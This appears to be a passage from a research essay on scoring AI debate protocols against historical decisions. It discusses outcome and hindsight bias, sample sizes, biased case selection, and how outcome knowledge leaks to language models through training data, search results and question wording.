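0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.2*a*.

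Suppose good decisions turn out well 60% of the time and bad decisions turn out badly 60% of the time. If judges are scored against outcomes, a judge who always recognizes a good decision scores 60%, and one who guesses scores 50%. If one debate protocol leads judges to the right answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, their measured scores are 56% and 52%, so luck reduces a gap of 20 percentage points to 4.

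The standard formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of cases each protocol needs:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a difference between 56% and 52% requires about 2,430 cases per protocol. Comparing the protocols using direct, correct labels of decision quality would require about 79 cases each.

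The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect label, including an expert's opinion. In this example, a result is exactly as informative as the opinion of an expert who judges decision quality correctly 60% of the time.

| How often the label is right about quality | Measured scores of the two protocols | Cases needed per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (results, in this example) | 56% and 52% | about 2,430 |
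| 70% | 62% and 54% | about 594 |
| 80% | 68% and 56% | about 253 |
| 90% | 74% and 58% | about 134 |
| 100% | 80% and 60% | about 79 |

Running both protocols on the same cases slightly reduces the number needed, to about 2,150 if their judges err independently of each other. If sound decisions succeeded only 55% of the time and unsound ones 45%, the number needed with separate cases would rise to about 9,800. Kenton and colleagues' whole experiment used 1,152 questions taken from existing datasets, whereas somebody would have to assemble each policy case from archives.

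All these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent of luck, so that among sound decisions, for instance, the judge is no more likely to approve the ones that happened to succeed. A judge who remembers the results breaks this assumption. A judge who remembered every result and voted accordingly would score 100% in this example but be right about decision quality only 60% of the time. A perfect judge of quality would score 60%, so a score well above that over many cases would suggest that the judge or the debaters knew something about the results.

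### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

Results can mislead researchers who look only at the extreme ones. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a rare event may indicate poor forecasting ability, which they define as low average accuracy over many forecasts.

Their model has forecasters who see a noisy signal of what is coming. A version with invented numbers shows why the conclusion follows. Let *x* be a new product's eventual sales, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The forecaster sees

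*s* = *x* + *e*,

where *e* is noise that varies as much as sales do. Because half the variation in the signal is noise, the most accurate forecast is *s*/2. A forecaster who overreacts takes the signal at face value and forecasts *s*.

A product is a hit if its sales are more than two standard deviations above average. If sales are normally distributed, about one product in 44 is a hit. If the noise is also normally distributed, the overreacting forecaster predicts about 64% of the hits and the careful one about 6%. An employer who looked only at hits would therefore hire the overreacting forecaster, even though that forecaster's mean squared error over all products is twice as large as the careful one's.

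Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts fit this pattern. The professional forecasts were three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation made for the *Wall Street Journal*. According to *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Warwick Business School's summary of the work, those who had a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

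The finding is about forecasts, but it suggests a problem with tests built from famous decisions. Leaders who take large risks on weak evidence probably account for more than their share of both triumphs and disasters. If a researcher picks the triumphs and treats each leader's choice as the correct answer, judges will score well for approving gambles. The missile crisis could be one of these gambles if Acheson was right. A good record over many ordinary decisions is still evidence of good judgment, because luck averages out over many results.

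### Alternatives to scoring by results

One way to make better use of a known result is to ask the judge for a probability instead of a verdict. After a debate about swine flu, the judge could state the chance of an epidemic by the following spring. The usual score for such answers is the Brier score, which *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, an analysis of 1,793 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives as

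*B* = (*p* − *f*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *f* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is *q*, the score will on average be

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The other term is due to chance and is the same for every forecaster who answers the question.

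An adviser who gave a 20% chance in March 1976 would have scored 0.04, and one who gave 2% would have scored 0.0004. The lower score doesn't show that 2% was the better estimate. If the true chance was 20%, researchers would need roughly 155 independent questions like this one to show reliably that the adviser who said 20% was the better forecaster.

That is far fewer than 2,430, though the two numbers measure different things. A Brier score measures the accuracy of beliefs about what will happen, but not how much each outcome matters. A judge could have estimated the chance of an epidemic very well and still weighed the consequences badly. A Brier score also cannot be calculated for a forecast about an option that nobody chose.

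Experts could instead rate how the decision was made. Researchers would give them the case file without the result and ask whether the decision-maker considered the obvious options, sought the available evidence and gave sensible weight to the risks. According to the table above, experts who are right 80% of the time would reduce the number of cases needed from about 2,430 to about 253. But the calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent of the judge's. If the same eloquent argument misleads both, they will agree, and the protocol will get credit for a mistake. The experts should therefore work from the case file without seeing the debate.

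Results can then be used to check the experts' ratings. In the invented example, decisions that a perfect rater calls sound succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%. Researchers would need about 95 decisions in each group to detect that difference, or about 270 if the raters are right 80% of the time. If no difference appears in a sample of that size, the ratings probably don't measure decision quality. The check works only if the raters don't know the results, which may be impossible to ensure for a famous decision. Otherwise, outcome bias could produce the difference by itself.

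Courts have long faced the same problem. In the United States, the business judgment rule limits directors' liability for decisions that turned out badly. Strohmaier and colleagues quote the courts' reasoning that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device" for evaluating such decisions. Judges generally ask whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, not whether a judge would have made the same choice.

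The rule can also count against directors whose decision had an attractive result. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached their duty by approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with little preparation, even though the agreed price was well above the shares' market price.

However, the business judgment rule is too permissive to supply reference answers. It is meant for deciding when directors should pay damages, and two boards could make opposite choices on the same facts without either being liable. Someone applying a similar standard to the 1976 decision might fault its haste, but would probably accept either mass vaccination or a stockpile if Ford had considered both properly. A debate has to end in a verdict for one of the options. Expert ratings can supply that verdict, so they are the best of the alternatives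 for questions about choices, provided that somebody has checked them against results. Probability forecasts are better for the factual questions within a case.

### What language models do with chance results

Chance results can sway language models as well as human raters, although models might seem a convenient replacement because researchers can hide the result from them or vary it at will. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what happens when a model writes itself a lesson from a single lucky or unlucky result and reads it before its next decision.

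The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task and two tools that could do it. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A scripted earlier run had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned that run either a success or a temporary failure. The model then wrote a lesson from the run, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system that lets AI agents store lessons from past tasks. A new session of the same model received the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and named the tool it would call first.

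The better tool was always still the better choice after one more failure. But when the eleven models had read a lesson written from that failure, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases on average. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, they did so in only 0.4% of cases, although they saw the same log and knew about the same failure. Lessons about lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. The models then chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

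Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. After a failed run, ReasoningBank's instructions direct the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent such a failure, which presupposes that something was wrong with the run. Baron and Hershey noticed that governments, similarly, seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The Harvard study of swine flu was also a response to a programme that had gone badly.

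Choosing the worse tool was not always a clear error. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, it had no such statement, so a tool that had recently failed might now be broken. Allowing for the effect of the irrelevant note, the lesson raised choices of the worse tool by more after a failure than after a success. The difference was about 4 percentage points in worlds with the statement and 18 points in worlds without it. The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

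A three-sentence note in the writing instructions, asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, lowered the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model. The experiment included no failures that were real warnings, so it doesn't show whether these changes would make models ignore results they should learn from.

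The recorded decision in a similar case can also influence a model. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request for something like a refund, and three past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 percentage points on nine policies paraphrased from real ones, even though each request and policy stayed the same.

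The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Yao and colleagues tested this by removing the recorded decisions. DeepSeek then approved the request 26 points less often when it was shown with cases that deserved approval than with cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison.

These records didn't include the outcomes of the decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would copy a choice because it had succeeded. The recorded decisions also had a much larger effect when they closely matched the request. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points with near-copies of the request and 9 points with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Past policy decisions are rarely near-copies of one another, so the 9-point effect is probably the better guide to what would happen if a debater cited Ford's decision in an argument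 about a new vaccine.

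## Hindsight bias in the reference answers and in the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Expert ratings can serve as reference answers only if the experts judge a decision by what people knew when it was made. But experts on a famous decision nearly always know how it turned out, and telling them to ignore the outcome helps less than one might expect.

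Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with outcome bias. Suppose an expert who knows that swine flu never spread in 1976 says that any competent adviser would have put the risk at 1% that March. If the same expert would have said 10% without knowing the outcome, that is hindsight bias. Another expert might accept that the risk was 10% and still think worse of Ford's decision because no epidemic came. That is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured. Researchers can expose outcome bias by asking for the probability and the rating of the decision separately, but this does not help with hindsight bias, which affects the probability itself.

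### How an ending changes the judgment of what came before

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students assigned probabilities totalling 100% to four possible endings.

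One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that reported one of the endings, a different one for each group, so three of these groups read something false. With 20 students in each group, the average probabilities were:

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
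| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading this multiplied the odds they gave the ending by between 1.2 and 3.5, with an average of about 2. The effect was larger for unexpected endings.

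The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. In one version of the experiment, they rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory. Students who read no ending gave it 4.28.

Fischhoff then told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending overestimated what others had known without it. An expert rating an official's decision can make a similar mistake. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. *I knew it all along* (Von der Beck, 2018), a dissertation on hindsight bias, cites a later experiment in which people still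 showed the bias after Fischhoff had told them about it and asked them to avoid it.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database lists two failures and one success in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The successful replication, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to disregard the outcome. The evidence for the bias extends well beyond the 1975 work, since *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias. The size of the effect in any particular case is much less certain.

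Even a moderate effect could change a reference answer. Suppose an expert who didn't know the ending would have put the risk of a swine flu epidemic at 8%. On the invented figures used earlier for Ford's programme, vaccinating everyone was worthwhile if the risk was above about 5%, so the reference answer would be "vaccinate". If learning that no epidemic came doubles the expert's odds for that ending, the estimated risk falls to about 4% and the reference answer changes. With the smallest of Fischhoff's effects, the estimate would fall only to about 7% and the answer would stay the same. The smaller effect may be more realistic here, because a winter without an epidemic was the more likely ending, and likely endings influenced Fischhoff's students less. But the finished reference answer wouldn't show how far the expert's estimate had moved.

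Some of the change may be reasonable learning. Fischhoff points out that nobody can say what the true probability of a unique war was, and that a person who has seen several similar wars may properly learn from the result of another. Roese and Vohs argue that whether to use such knowledge depends on the purpose. Someone planning the next vaccination programme should use everything learned from 1976, but someone judging Ford's decision should not, because even a well-founded update relies on information he didn't have.

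### Three ways to have known it all along

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, each of which can affect a reference answer. One is memory distortion, a false recollection of one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). The swine flu advisers gave estimates in interviews long afterwards, and some may have been more worried in March 1976 than they remembered.

Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. A historian might conclude that the Fort Dix virus was bound to die out. Foreseeability is the belief that one would have predicted the event oneself. A reader of that history might then think anybody sensible would have stored the vaccine and waited.

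These components can occur separately. As von der Beck notes, people can remember their own forecast of an election perfectly and still feel the result was inevitable. Diaries and minutes therefore correct false memories of what someone predicted, but they don't stop a historian from seeing the outcome as inevitable.

The feeling that an outcome was inevitable seems to come largely from explaining it. People look for causes of the ending they know, give those causes more weight, and neglect facts that pointed elsewhere. According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is stronger when the story is better. This is a problem for reference answers based on good histories, because historians are supposed to explain why things happened.

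Courts have tried to solve the problem with an instruction. Roese and Vohs write that in many countries the law allows defendants to be judged only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. In one of their examples, a doctor examines an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye, a later X-ray shows a tumour, and a medical witness who has seen the later image testifies that the doctor should have spotted it. Roese and Vohs cite half a dozen studies in which hindsight bias affected judgments of a defendant's conduct despite the rule. An expert who writes a reference answer works under much the same instruction, and there is little reason to expect the instruction to work better there.

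### Bias in the written sources

Reference answers taken from existing accounts may also contain hindsight bias. Wikipedia can be used to check for this because it keeps the past versions of its articles. Von der Beck's dissertation includes a study, with Aileen Oeberst and others, of 33 events in six categories, including elections, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event, the researchers retrieved three versions of the German Wikipedia article: the last one from before the event, the first one to report it, and the one from eight weeks later. Ten coders rated how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely, on a scale from 1 to 5.

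Only the articles in the disaster category changed significantly. Their later versions suggested the disaster more strongly than the versions from before it. An article on a nuclear power station, for example, might read more like a warning after an accident there. The first versions to report a disaster showed no such change. It appeared only in the versions from eight weeks later, perhaps because authors had had time to look for causes. Each category had only five or six events, so the study could easily have missed smaller changes in the other categories.

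Phrases such as "it was not surprising that" would be easy to delete, but they were rare and did not become more common. An article can follow Wikipedia's rules on neutral tone and reliable sources and still include mainly the facts that pointed to the eventual outcome, so an editor who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong.

The coders also knew the outcome when they rated the later versions, so some of the bias could have been their own. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people read eleven invented newspaper articles about a dam in the Pyrenees. Some articles described its modern construction, and others reported protests about its safety. Some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote an article by Wikipedia's rules, either alone or in a group of three. Articles by people who knew of the collapse scored 2.49 on a five-point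 scale of how strongly the text suggested a disaster, and the others scored 1.92. Writing in a group made no significant difference.

In a further study, biased articles produced hindsight bias in readers who had never heard of the event and increased it in readers who already knew the outcome. An expert who reads about a case before writing its reference answer may therefore become less able to reconstruct how uncertain the decision-maker was.

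This evidence doesn't mean that test builders should avoid encyclopedias altogether. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, 2019) conclude that the site does better than individual people. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (*What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work*, 2023) used one field study and three experiments to investigate where the bias in articles comes from. But test builders are often drawn to past decisions that ended badly, which are more like the disasters than the sports results.

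### Language models as raters

Using a language model to write the reference answers might not remove the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, with 30,000 small management problems. Each test gave a model two nearly identical prompts, one of which contained something that might trigger the bias, and compared its answers. The paper found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. Newer models have since replaced all 20.

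*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested current models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. To invent an example, an item might describe a woman dropping a glass and ask how likely it was to break. The models first estimated the probability of each result without being told what had happened. In other runs, Jhang told them that one of the results had occurred and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. Some of these prompts also explicitly told the models to set the result aside.

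With the instruction, four configurations (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings) gave lower estimates than they had in foresight, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them. The average drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Sonnet and by 0.85 points for Gemini at its high setting, which still left Gemini below its foresight estimates.

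The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and mentions that the items are public, so the models may have seen them before. Overcorrection would also be a problem for reference answers, because it would make the actual outcome look less foreseeable than it was. A model might then excuse an official who ignored a plain warning.

Everyday situations also leave little room for the selective explanations that seem to drive the bias in people. A policy case can have hundreds of pages of evidence, and a rater can select from it to explain almost any outcome. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines did show shifts consistent with hindsight bias. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model is free of the bias on policy cases, or that it has the same bias as people.

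### A system that uses hindsight on purpose

Hindsight can be useful for training a forecaster. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts whether an announced takeover will go ahead as agreed, attract a higher bid or collapse. For each deal in the training data, an AI agent that could see everything that happened later wrote a post-mortem identifying the early signs that had turned out to matter. GPT-5.1 then wrote a report on the deal as if forecasting from an earlier date. The researchers told it to base every claim on documents from before that date, and to use the post-mortem only to decide which information deserved attention.

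They trained GPT-4o on these reports and tested it on 404 later deals. Its Brier score, weighted so that good and bad outcomes for shareholders counted equally, was 0.151, compared with 0.183 without the hindsight guidance (lower is better). Because the system had not learned how the test deals ended, the improvement is good evidence that the method teaches a model which facts to look for.

A report written with hindsight would make a poor reference answer. For example, a takeover might collapse because a pension fund with 6% of the shares opposed it, when the only early sign was a mild complaint in a footnote to a company filing. On the decision date, the obvious danger was that a competition authority would block the deal. The report would give the footnote a prominent place, and researchers who used the report to score a debate would mark down a judge who had sensibly concentrated on the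 competition authority.

Every statement in such a report could be true, cited and based on facts from before the decision. A search for later facts would find none, because knowledge of the outcome would have affected only which earlier facts were included and emphasized. Human experts may also select facts this way without intending to, as seems to have happened in the disaster articles.

### Why famous cases give their answers away

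Hindsight also affects which decisions people remember. In 2000 the founders of Netflix, then a small company that rented DVDs by post, offered to sell it to the video rental chain Blockbuster, reportedly for $50 million. Blockbuster declined. It went bankrupt in 2010, while Netflix grew into one of the world's largest entertainment companies, and business writers now often use the refusal as an example of a terrible decision.

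The best-known accounts of the meeting come from Netflix's founders, Marc Randolph and Reed Hastings, who each told the story in a book about two decades later. Blockbuster's former managers have their own reputations to protect. A fair case file would need to include Blockbuster's internal papers from the time and the facts that Netflix was losing money and many internet companies were failing that year. We also don't know what would have happened if Blockbuster had said yes, since a Netflix owned by a chain of video shops might never have moved into streaming.

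People tend to forget the offers that a company was right to decline. Suppose 100 start-ups offer to sell themselves to a large company, and 3 of the offers would have been worth accepting. A manager who refuses them all is right 97 times, but years later people remember only the 3 mistakes. If a researcher builds a test from those 3 cases, a judge who would buy any company at any price gets full marks.

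The same thing happens on a larger scale when failures are more likely than successes to become famous. Let *f* be the share of all decisions that fail, and let a failure be *k* times as likely as a success to become famous. The share of failures among famous decisions is then

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If 30% of decisions fail and *k* is 6, failures make up 72% of the famous ones. Suppose the reference answers also condemn every failure and approve every success. A judge who always votes against what the decision-maker did, without reading the debate, would then be right on 72% of famous cases but only 30% of all decisions. A score of 72% would not look suspicious, because human judges scored close to that with consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

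Using equal numbers of failures and successes reduces this judge's score to 50%, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. If the famous failures are mostly refusals, like Blockbuster's, and the famous successes are mostly bold purchases, as they might be, a judge who always voted for the bold option would do well on both. The test would also need purchases that were wrong and refusals that were right, although refusals that were right are rarely written about.

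### What the remedies cost and what they miss

The most direct way to avoid bad case selection is to sample from a complete register. Jajal and colleagues came close to this by collecting 1,648 bids for public companies from 2022 to 2025 under fixed criteria, which excluded small deals and purchases of minority stakes. About 84% of the deals went through, so a collection of business failures would have left most of them out. A test of debate on vaccine policy could similarly use every recommendation that CDC's advisory committee made over ten years.

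Most cases in a register are dull, but researchers have to prepare a case file and a reference answer for each one they use. With a failure rate of 16%, they would have to go through about 600 deals to find 100 that failed. Registers also leave out cases that nobody recorded. Jajal and colleagues' data begin with public announcements, so they omit offers that a company turned down in private, as Blockbuster did. Even a representative sample can have biased reference answers.

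The best remedy for hindsight bias in the reference answers is to use raters who don't know the outcome. This is feasible for an obscure decision by a provincial government but hardly for the Cuban missile crisis. Specialists are the most likely to know the outcome, so researchers may have to use less expert raters or change names and dates. Those changes can remove details that mattered, and a good specialist may recognise the case anyway.

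Raters who aren't told the outcome can still guess it. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible conjecture about what happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge did. Raters who suspect they are reading about a disaster may therefore judge as if they knew it was one. Mixing in ordinary decisions from a register would give them less reason to suspect it.

Even raters who don't know the outcome depend on whoever compiled the case file. If the compiler knew the outcome, the file may include a footnote like the pension fund's and omit twenty others that turned out not to matter. Limiting the file to documents written before the outcome keeps out later facts but doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still chooses the documents. A better rule is to include a whole set defined in advance, such as every paper that went to the President's meeting. This makes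 the files longer, and the papers may themselves be one-sided, as Sencer's memorandum was.

Researchers can also freeze the reference answer on the decision date. They ask experts to record their preferred option, reasons and probabilities while the decision is still open, and allow no changes afterwards, so hindsight cannot affect the answer. The researchers may then wait years for an outcome to compare it with. For older decisions, they would need an assessment written at the time, preferably by someone without a stake in the choice. A frozen answer also retains the mistakes of its period. In 1976 a panel of specialists might have agreed on mass vaccination partly because many of them believed that pandemics came in a regular cycle.

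A quicker measure is to ask whoever writes a reference answer to explain how the opposite outcome could have occurred. Roese and Vohs report that considering alternative explanations can reduce hindsight bias. Writing the explanation takes perhaps an hour per case, but it doesn't remove the bias entirely, and the researchers can't tell how much remains.

Researchers can estimate how much hindsight bias affects the reference answers with a version of Fischhoff's experiment. They give three groups of raters the same case file, and tell one group the true outcome, another the opposite outcome, and the third no outcome. If the ratings differ between the groups, knowing the outcome is affecting them. The group that was told no outcome then provides the reference answers, and the differences between the groups show how far to distrust answers from experts who knew the outcome.

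To reliably detect a difference between 50% approval among uninformed raters and 60% among those told that the decision succeeded, the check needs about 385 independent ratings in each group. Having each rater judge many cases reduces the number of people needed but makes the ratings less independent. The opposite outcome must also be believable, which rules out famous cases, and researchers must tell participants afterwards that it was false. Because all three groups read the same case file, the check cannot detect bias in the choice of documents.

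Comparing ratings from experts who know a decision's outcome with ratings from experts who don't is most useful as a trial on a few dozen obscure cases, before the researchers commission the full set of reference answers. If the two groups' ratings are nearly the same, the researchers have some reason to use informed experts on similar cases. If the ratings differ widely, they should leave out the famous decisions, because they have no uninformed raters for those.

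## How models come to know the outcome, and how this is measured

Information about how a case ended may reach the debaters and the judge through their training data, search results or the wording of the question, even when raters who have never heard of the case write its reference answer.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies leakage through training data. In a backtest, a model forecasts events as of a past date, and researchers score the forecasts against known results. The training data usually includes text written after that date. Any article about the result or its consequences can help the model, even if the model never saw the test question. Searching the training data for copies of the question would therefore miss this leakage.

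Researchers could limit tests to decisions made after a model's knowledge cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt gave the model's cutoff as November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, but a model's denial is still poor evidence that it lacks the information.

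### Outcomes revealed by the question or by a search

Anyone who knows when a test took place can work out the answers to some of its questions. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, and one of their examples is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036, so if researchers are scoring the question before then, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found logical leakage in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

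Questions written after the event can also leak the outcome through what their writers did not ask. Suppose a company shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. Someone writing questions from the news in late 2025 is unlikely to ask this, because newspapers write less about closed companies. A model that sees such a question about a company can therefore infer that the company probably survived.

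Questions based on news reports also tend to be oddly specific. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that dataset, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so many of the answers must have been predictable from the wording alone.

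A policy case can have the same weakness. If researchers add the option of storing the swine flu vaccine, which the memorandum to President Ford left out, a model might infer that they added it because later critics preferred it.

Search leakage occurs when a search restricted to pages from before a certain date returns information from after it. The simplest cause is a page with content newer than its listed date. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article can appear beside new headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel prize announced that October.

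Search results can reveal information about the outcome even when every page is correctly dated and was written before the decision. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to pages from before December 2018. Although Wuhan is a very large city, the results prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which became famous only after Covid-19 emerged. This is probably because today's search engine ranks old pages using what people have since come to care about. In a debate about how much a government should have spent on pandemic preparedness in 2018, such results could show a debater which risk mattered.

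### Asking for the outcome

The most direct test of memory is to give a model a date and ask what happened. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) named each quarter from 2000 to 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of American economic growth was above or below an annual rate of 2%. They scored each quarter by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers, and summarised the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen quarter above 2% scores higher than a randomly chosen quarter below 2%.

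Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, but a model that cannot know the answers may do better. Arunkumar and colleagues showed this with ChronoGPT, a family of small vintage models, which are language models trained only on text from before a chosen date. The version whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. It presumably associated some dates or periods with growth and happened to be right. The fairest baseline is therefore the score that a model with no knowledge of the outcomes gets on the same questions.

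Arunkumar and colleagues built such a baseline by putting each question to a ChronoGPT version whose training data ended before the relevant quarter. It scored 0.48, while seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven leads remained significant after correcting for seven comparisons. The 2024 version of ChronoGPT, which could have seen nearly all the answers, scored 0.64, and the modern models' lead over it was not significant after the same correction. The modern models seem to remember which years were good, but perhaps not which quarters. When the comparison was limited to quarters of the same year, they scored only 0.53 to 0.62, and there were too few quarters to tell whether this was better than guessing.

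In a second set of questions, the models were given a date on which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had changed its interest rate, and had to say whether it had raised or lowered the rate. Vintage models that could not know the answer scored 0.79 on 31 of these decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain this score and drew no conclusion from the test. Without the vintage models, they might have taken the modern models' scores of up to 0.95 as proof that those models remembered the outcomes.

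A model may also remember an outcome without using it. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, and added their readings to a statistical forecast of growth. Replacing the readings of vintage models, which could not have known later events, with those of models that could have known them changed the forecast error by between −3.4% and +0.9%. With 50 quarters of data, the comparison could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more, so it doesn't show whether memory helped.

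This test is harder to run on policy cases. A model given only a date, such as 22 March 1976, may not link it to any decision, so researchers have to name the decision, and the name may suggest the answer. The test also needs a large set of cases and a vintage model able to understand them.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Another common check compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If accuracy is lower on the later events, researchers suspect that the model remembered the earlier results.

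Zhang and Stadie show that a model's forecasts can get worse with time even if it has memorised no results, so a drop in accuracy can be a misleading sign of memorisation. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, using only events at least 30 days after each model's cutoff so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by up to 0.061 on a measure based on the Brier score. This happens because models know more about the world near their cutoff than about the world a year later.

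The problem cannot be solved by adding more questions. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on events before the cutoff, and *m*₀ the score it would have had without any knowledge of the results. The inflation caused by contamination is

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*.

Researchers observe only the measured Brier score, *m*. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the inflation, *B*, could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*. If *m* is 0.15, *B* could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Using more questions would make *m* more precise but would not narrow that range.

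Zhang and Stadie therefore use information from outside the backtest. One method is to look for a sudden change at the cutoff, assuming that a model's forecasting ability changes gradually but its memory of results stops there. Another is to compare the model with a second one that has seen none of the results. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the second model's goes from 0.17 to 0.21 on the same questions. The scores worsen by 0.06 and 0.04, so *B* is the difference, 0.02, and the first model's adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.17. This assumes that both models would otherwise have lost the same amount of accuracy, and using a second model that is too weak can exaggerate the contamination.

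To test these methods where the answer was known, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same collection of text, except that only one copy's documents stated the results of forecasting questions. They varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. One document stating the result improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Without such documents, the two copies showed no detectable difference. The search for a jump at the cutoff also detected the contamination, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted results were "no", so the contaminated copy leaned towards "no" and did worse on later questions.

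Partial memory can distort a score almost as much as full memory. If memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true result, it multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². For example, if a model would forecast a 20% chance of the swine flu epidemic without any memory of the outcome, a vague memory that moved the forecast halfway to zero would cut its Brier score from 0.04 to 0.01, which is three-quarters of the reduction that full memory would give.

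The benefit is also largest when the result was surprising. With 64 documents per question, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Decisions often become famous because few people expected their outcomes.

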